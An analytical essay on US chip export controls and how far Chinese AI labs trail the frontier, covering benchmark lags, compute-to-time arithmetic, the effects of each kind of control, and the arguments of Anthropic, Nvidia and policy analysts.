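The May figure comes from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). It is an average since January for models whose weights anyone can download, many of which are Chinese. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. BOFIT (2026), an institute of Finland's central bank, cites the seven-month figure for Chinese models specifically.

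Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, made observers more optimistic in July. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, estimated that the gap had narrowed from 6–9 months to 3–5. Z.ai told investors it could do better than K3 with a model of the same size, but did not plan to release one soon.

Z.ai's models lead other open-weight models in cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 to be the best open-weight model at the time of its tests. CAISI, a US government testing centre, reached a similar conclusion but rated GLM-5.2 significantly below the strongest closed American models. By October, its successor, GLM-5.3, was the top open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber tests.

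Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in mid-November, so there has been little time for independent testing. DeepSeek was clearly the best-known Chinese lab in early 2025, but it now competes with several others of similar or higher standing.

### Why the true lag may be longer

Benchmarks can make a trailing developer look closer to the frontier than it is, because distillation and tuning for well-known tests can raise scores more than they raise broad ability. In AISI's tests, the gap also depended on the type of task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as a model Anthropic had released four months earlier, but on long exercises in simulated computer networks it was level with one released seven months earlier.

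The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. In early 2026, a four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If the frontier then began to move twice as fast, the same lag would correspond to 16 points.

Unreleased models are another reason to be cautious about estimates of the lag. Researchers measure it from the date an American lab releases a model, but the lab may have been using the model internally for some time. If an American lab has a model for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab finishes a matching model four months after the release, the real lag is seven months. Chinese labs also hold models back before release, so the measured lag is off only by the difference between the two delays.

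Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, warned at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American companies had models they had not released and that the gap "may actually be widening". At the same event, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the world in three to five years, and called even that very optimistic. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the chances were fairly high. All three spoke before the strong Chinese releases of the summer.

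The measured lag is shorter than the difference in chips alone would suggest. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. A lag of four months then corresponds to a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute (15^(4/12)), and a lag of seven months to a 4.9-fold gap (15^(7/12)). Epoch AI describes Chinese labs as having around a tenth of the leaders' compute. Good methods, distillation, models tuned for tests, and slower growth at the frontier than these rates assume could all explain why the lag implies a smaller gap than that.

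### The missing comparison

We can't tell from the lag alone whether export controls have worked. We would also need to know how good Chinese models would be if Chinese companies had been free to buy any chips since 2022. Suppose the lag has stayed at about seven months. The controls have added five months if Chinese labs would have cut the lag to two with free access to chips, but they have added nothing if weak revenue or a lack of experience would have kept it at seven anyway.

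Chinese labs have also narrowed the lag with stockpiled and smuggled chips, rented capacity and distillation, while American labs have widened it by adding compute quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder to train on their models' outputs. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, those restrictions could be part of the reason, along with the shortage of chips.

The closest available comparison is between Tencent and Alibaba in 2025. Both were rich Chinese platforms with established AI teams, but Alibaba had its own chips and more capacity abroad. Tencent's investment fell when it couldn't get chips, which is good evidence that the restrictions reduced its compute. Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips and Washington's changing signals also contributed, alongside export controls. The comparison doesn't show how much better Tencent's models would have been with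 more chips, because the two companies also differ in their researchers and priorities.

Lau's warning about Hunyuan links the November rule to a delay at one company. Tencent expected a longer training schedule after the rule than it had expected before. Lau didn't say how long the delay would be, though, and Tencent may still find other chips.

Mistral, a French developer that can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, offers a rougher comparison. Epoch AI nevertheless ranked a Chinese model first among open-weight models in cyber tasks, so access to chips is evidently not enough to put a developer ahead. But Mistral has far less money than ByteDance or Tencent, so its record can't show what those companies would do with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips.

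## How does the answer change what export controls can achieve?

Chip controls hurt China's large platforms most directly, because those companies have money they can't spend on chips. For start-ups, the controls mainly raise prices. By the usual estimates of progress, a single control changes China's lag by a few months. A two-year lag would probably require China's stock of chips to almost stop growing.

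### The same rule for three different labs

Thrift, Quota and Novice are the imaginary labs from the simple model at the start, and each has effective compute of 50,000. Thrift is short of money, Quota can't obtain more chips, and Novice's methods are a quarter as efficient as the others'. The table shows each lab's effective compute after each change, made on its own.

| Change | Thrift | Quota | Novice |
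|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Limit of 100,000 chips per lab | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Limit of 40,000 chips per lab | 40,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips cost 50% more | 33,333 | 50,000 | 33,333 |
| Every lab learns the best methods | 50,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |

Thrift can afford only 50,000 chips, so a limit of 100,000 doesn't affect it, but a higher price does. If chips cost 50% more, Thrift loses a third of its compute. Quota could still afford 133,000 chips at that price, far more than sellers will supply, but it gets one fewer chip for each chip cut from the limit.

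Novice loses half its compute under the 100,000 limit, but it could easily recover by learning the other labs' methods, which would raise its effective compute to 100,000, twice what it had before the rule. A government that wants to hold back a lab like Novice should therefore worry more about stolen research, distillation and competition for experienced researchers. If Novice's training recipe has also reached a ceiling, taking away some of its chips may have almost no effect at first.

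Tencent was in Quota's position in 2025. China's start-ups have much less money, but the controls still affect them by helping to keep chip prices in China far above those elsewhere. Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that export controls and a lack of capital both limit the start-ups' compute.

Money also limits what China would buy if there were no controls. By Rhodium's forecasts, American companies will spend about 5.8 times as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as Chinese companies. At those spending levels, the United States would add nearly six times as much compute as China that year even if both could buy the same chips at the same price. The ratio would probably be lower without controls, since Chinese companies would have reason to spend more if they could buy better chips.

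### Converting a compute gap into time

A simple formula gives the time a follower needs to match the leader's current model:

Years = log(gap in effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in the follower's effective compute)

If the follower's compute grows fourfold a year and its methods improve threefold, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A tenfold gap then takes log 10 ÷ log 12 = 0.93 years to close, or about 11 months. If the follower's chip stock stops growing and only its methods improve, the same gap takes log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years to close. The table gives the delay in months for other gaps and growth rates.

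| Gap | Compute ×4, methods ×3 | Compute ×4, methods ×1.6 | Compute ×4, methods ×10 | No new compute, methods ×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| 30-fold | 16 | 22 | 11 | 37 |

As in the earlier table of delays, the calculation assumes that both labs get new methods at once and benefit from them equally. It also assumes that both use the same share of their compute for training. The measured lag of three to seven months suggests that 11 months is too long for Chinese labs.

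Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for stricter controls, cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its rules, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. Anthropic suggests that tighter rules and limits on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

If the follower's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, an 11-fold gap gives a lead of 11.6 months, just short of the bottom of that range. A 24-month lead would need either a 144-fold gap or an 11-fold gap with the follower's effective compute growing only 3.3-fold a year. To keep growth that low while the follower's methods still improved threefold a year, its chip stock could grow by just 10% a year. Limits on distillation would help by slowing the improvement in methods. But if methods improve 60-fold a year, the highest estimate Barnett cites, an 11-fold gap lasts only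 about five months.

The same formula gives a rough value for individual decisions, again at twelvefold growth:

| Decision or event | Change in China's compute | Change in lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies lose all the capacity they rent abroad | −36% | 2 months longer |
| Chips cost 50% more and budgets stay the same | −33% | 2 months longer |
| Chinese companies buy 3 million H200s | +107% | 3.5 months shorter |

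Widening the gap from the 5.8-fold difference in spending to Anthropic's 11-fold would add about three months. These figures treat China as a single lab, so they can be badly wrong for a particular company. Alibaba and ByteDance, for example, reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asia, so a strict remote-access rule could delay those two by much more than two months.

Slower growth in compute does more damage over time than a one-off loss. If America's compute quadruples every year and China's doubles, the ratio between them doubles every year. America's head start then grows by about 3.3 months a year.

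### Training, experiments and serving users

A national shortage of chips doesn't necessarily prevent a large training run. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 145 days, and that many chips would be less than 4% of the compute Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. A single company has much less compute. DeepSeek, with roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, would have needed about 19 months for the same run. Beijing could support a few frontier-sized runs by pooling chips, but it would have to take the chips from competing companies and their customers.

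A shortage of chips can also slow the search for better methods. Anthropic argues that better methods are "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because labs discover them by running experiments. In the simple model, though, methods and compute are substitutes because they multiply, so a lab with better methods can get the same result with less compute. Anthropic's claim that the leader can discover more is more convincing. If a shortage slowed the improvement in the follower's methods from threefold to 2.5-fold a year, the follower's lag would grow by roughly another month each year. The follower could reduce that loss by copying the leader's methods.

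Inference is harder to restrict than training, because a few chips can run a finished model. Barnett therefore thinks governments would find it far easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain it afterwards. An intelligence agency may need only a few copies of a model, while a company with hundreds of millions of users needs a vast number. Chip limits therefore slow commercial adoption much more than they slow military use of an existing model. They also leave Chinese labs with fewer customers, which makes it harder for them to pay for training.

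Chinese chips can already do much of the work of inference, so restrictions on Nvidia's chips matter less there than for pre-training. That could change if AI agents take over research, because a shortage of inference capacity would then slow progress on methods too.

### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

Chan expects export controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term, but thinks they may speed up China's chip industry later. Beijing had supported chipmakers for decades, but Chan says it increased its efforts after the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and again after the controls of 2022 and 2023. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese companies had 41%. Chinese chip manufacturers hope to raise output of advanced wafers fivefold within one to two years.

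Supporters of strict controls doubt that the controls caused this. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, told senators that China had succeeded in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. Anthropic adds that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the restrictions.

These examples show that China would have built up a chip industry anyway, but not how fast. Market share doesn't show that either, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei makes no more chips. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

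Huawei is in Quota's position. It has customers and money but can't get enough memory or factory capacity. More orders will raise its profits, but it can't make many more chips until it has more memory and better machines. For Washington, the worst combination may therefore be banning chips while letting China buy the machines to make them. Feith says China still buys large amounts of chipmaking equipment from Japanese and Dutch companies, and from American companies that export from plants abroad.

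How long export controls set China back depends on how much they speed up the growth of its compute. Suppose controls halve China's compute today but raise its annual growth from 50% to 80%. China would catch up with where it would have been without controls in just under four years, and then pull ahead. If controls raised growth only to 55%, catching up would take 21 years. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much controls actually change the growth rate.

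The choice also depends on when AI will matter most. Anthropic expects systems that transform the economy and the balance of power by 2028, so it has good reason to accept faster Chinese chip development in the 2030s. Someone who expects slower change should give that drawback more weight. In the Rhodium Group study *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) work backwards from possible outcomes in 2035. They think China's ability to compete in computing power will ultimately depend on whether it can build a self-sufficient chip supply chain.

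### The case for strict controls

Anthropic argues that even a short lead can be valuable. It gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese lab had developed such a model first, Beijing could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. Anthropic also fears that a very close race would push labs to release models before testing them properly.

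If these arguments are right, an extra two or three months may be quite valuable. But the lead helps defenders only if they get access to the new model and act on what it finds.

Feith sees China's complaints about shortages and its efforts to smuggle chips as signs that the controls are working. These are stronger evidence that the controls reduce China's compute than that they increase its lag. Anthropic's own paper says Chinese labs lack chips and also "the revenues and capital" to pay for enough compute. The more a lack of money holds these labs back, the less they would gain from looser controls.

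Strict controls have support in both American parties. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security. In the House, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect America's lead (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

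### The case for selling

In his written statement for the same hearing, Huang (2026) said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that the United States should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports his argument that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans would force Chinese chipmakers to innovate and become more competitive.

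The best support for this argument is that once a Chinese lab has paid to rewrite its code for Huawei's chips, it may not return to Nvidia, even if Washington later relaxes the rules. Chan warns that Chinese labs and chipmakers are now developing models and hardware together without American technology.

But an American licence can't create this dependence if Beijing discourages purchases, as it did with the H200. Selling chips to China might even help Huawei abroad. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese companies use American chips at home, which leaves Huawei free to export its own. Feith also rejects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as a measure of success, because American companies earn money from models, cloud services and applications too.

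Huang has said that China has "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. That is hard to believe of China's commercial labs, given what they pay for scarce Nvidia servers. But Huang was speaking partly about national security, and armed forces may need far fewer chips than labs. If he is right that China's armed forces have enough chips, stricter controls would do little to weaken them.

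Both Nvidia and Anthropic have money at stake. Huang put China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025, and Nvidia would like to sell to it. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and needs chips during a worldwide shortage, so it would gain if fewer went to China. Its chief executive, Amodei, opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing of Anthropic's paper "no coincidence". The company published it in May 2026, the month Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing.

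### Controls as a partial tool

Chan would keep the controls on the most advanced chips and on anything that helps China's armed forces. But he calls them only a partial solution, since Chinese labs have stayed close despite them. He wants most of the government's effort to go into strengthening American AI.

Goujon and colleagues agree that the controls keep China's total compute well below America's, but they worry that the United States may win a contest that matters less than it expects. China's government wants companies to use cheap, good AI in factories, devices and public services, and a model a few months behind the frontier is often enough for that. China also leads in energy, raw materials and connected devices, while electricity is the main limit on new data centres in the United States and its allies.

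Anthropic replies that a better model can speed up research in chips, biology and materials, so a lead in AI can become a lead in other technologies. Wide use of AI also requires a lot of inference, which chip controls make more expensive. Both sides could be right about different uses. A seven-month lag hardly matters to a factory that uses AI to spot faulty parts, but it could matter a great deal to someone trying to find software flaws before an attacker does.

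### Is compute a good measure of military danger?

Some critics think the controls limit the wrong thing. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that the computing power behind a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is as a weapon. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, on Nvidia devices about 14 times less powerful than an H200. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such systems need the right data and good engineering, but not a frontier-sized cluster.

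Gupta and Reddie also argue that American officials never clearly defined the military uses they wanted to prevent, so arguments about security easily turned into bargaining over trade and industry. They cite the H200 decision as an example. They add that compute limits favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. Gupta and Reddie propose defining the danger by an AI system's intended use and its demonstrated ability to cause harm, and continually updating the tests that measure this.

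Gupta and Reddie's critique is convincing for drones, targeting and much surveillance, but less so for cyberattacks, where the most capable general models have a clear advantage. They also cite DeepSeek's R1 as proof that developers can build leading models on chips that comply with the controls, but the H800s DeepSeek used did arithmetic as fast as H100s. Tests can measure what a finished model can do, but customs officers can count only chips, and a government that wants to slow the development of future models has little else to restrict.

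Chip controls can help slow China's general AI progress. They can also keep AI weapons from China's army, but only weapons that need a lot of compute.

### Side effects

Controls help Huawei win customers, though Beijing's own restrictions also keep Nvidia out. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, puts the opportunity at $70 billion. The estimate comes from commentary for investors and should carry little weight, especially since Huawei can't make enough chips to fill the gap Nvidia leaves. In the short run, Huawei may gain more in software, because more developers now test its tools and report faults.

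Scarcity also pushes Chinese labs to do more with each chip. Moonshot built a version of Kimi K2 around 4-bit numbers, which use less memory, and Z.ai adopted a DeepSeek method that processes long texts with less computation. American labs can copy these published methods, but the methods also make Chinese models cheap to run. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Chan reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for much of its customer service.

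While chips are scarce, Nvidia loses less revenue than the $50 billion market suggests, because it can sell many of the same chips elsewhere. The loss would grow if the worldwide shortage ended. Other companies also bear some of the cost. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries after the November rule. They estimate that this puts $11 billion or more of trade at risk in 2026. Data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put related loans on hold.

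Chinese retaliation may limit how far Washington can tighten export controls. In 2025, the Commerce Department briefly introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company in which they held at least a half stake. According to Feith, the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Goujon and colleagues point out that China dominates the supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries. By withholding them, it could disrupt American production of robots, cars and electronics, hurting many companies that have no part in the dispute over AI chips.

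### Which control fits which bottleneck?

The controls differ in whom they affect and how soon.

| Control | What it limits | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Compute of labs with money to spend | Within months | Smuggling |
| Remote access | Compute of companies that rent abroad | Within months | Customers can hide who owns them |
| High-bandwidth memory | Huawei's output | Mainly 2026 to 2028 | Smuggling and growing Chinese supply |
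| Chipmaking equipment | China's future chip production | Over several years | Japanese and Dutch sales |
| Limits on distillation | Access to the leader's know-how | As soon as labs can detect it | Doesn't stop original research |

A limit on finished chips is suited to restraining a company like Tencent in 2025. It serves Washington best when inspectors can find smuggled chips. The proposed Chip Security Act would require makers of advanced chips to add technical measures that help detect diversion. Nvidia already has one such system, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone. Enforcement can work even when some chips get through, because smugglers charge more when their risk rises, and start-ups on a fixed budget then buy fewer chips.

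Remote access matters most for platforms such as ByteDance and Alibaba. The November rule covers much of what they rent, but Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This gap is less worrying than chip sales, because American authorities can inspect a data centre on their own territory and could later cut off its foreign users, whereas they can't easily take back a chip in Shanghai. For the same reason, a government that wants to let Chinese companies use some American chips keeps more control by allowing rentals than by allowing sales.

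Memory controls suit the period to 2028, before CXMT's expansion eases Huawei's shortage of HBM. Feith thinks equipment controls may be the most important, because equipment determines how many chips China can make for itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called them crucial to keeping America's lead. The proposed MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to restrict equipment sales, and use American authority over foreign products if they refused.

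None of these controls deals with know-how directly. The November rule even removed the never-enforced export category for the weights of advanced closed models, according to Morrison Foerster. Feith supports a bill that would identify foreign companies that distil American models without permission and help the models' owners share information about those companies. Anthropic also wants Congress to state clearly that such distillation is illegal.

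Anthropic argues that chip limits would also hamper distillation, because a lab still needs some compute to train on the copied outputs. That is true of very large models, but DeepSeek's small distilled models needed little compute. For labs that lack know-how, pay and immigration policy may matter more than any export rule. Chan cites research showing that as many as half of the researchers represented at top AI conferences in 2022 were Chinese. When one of them moves to an American lab and stays, the United States gains that researcher's experience and China loses it.
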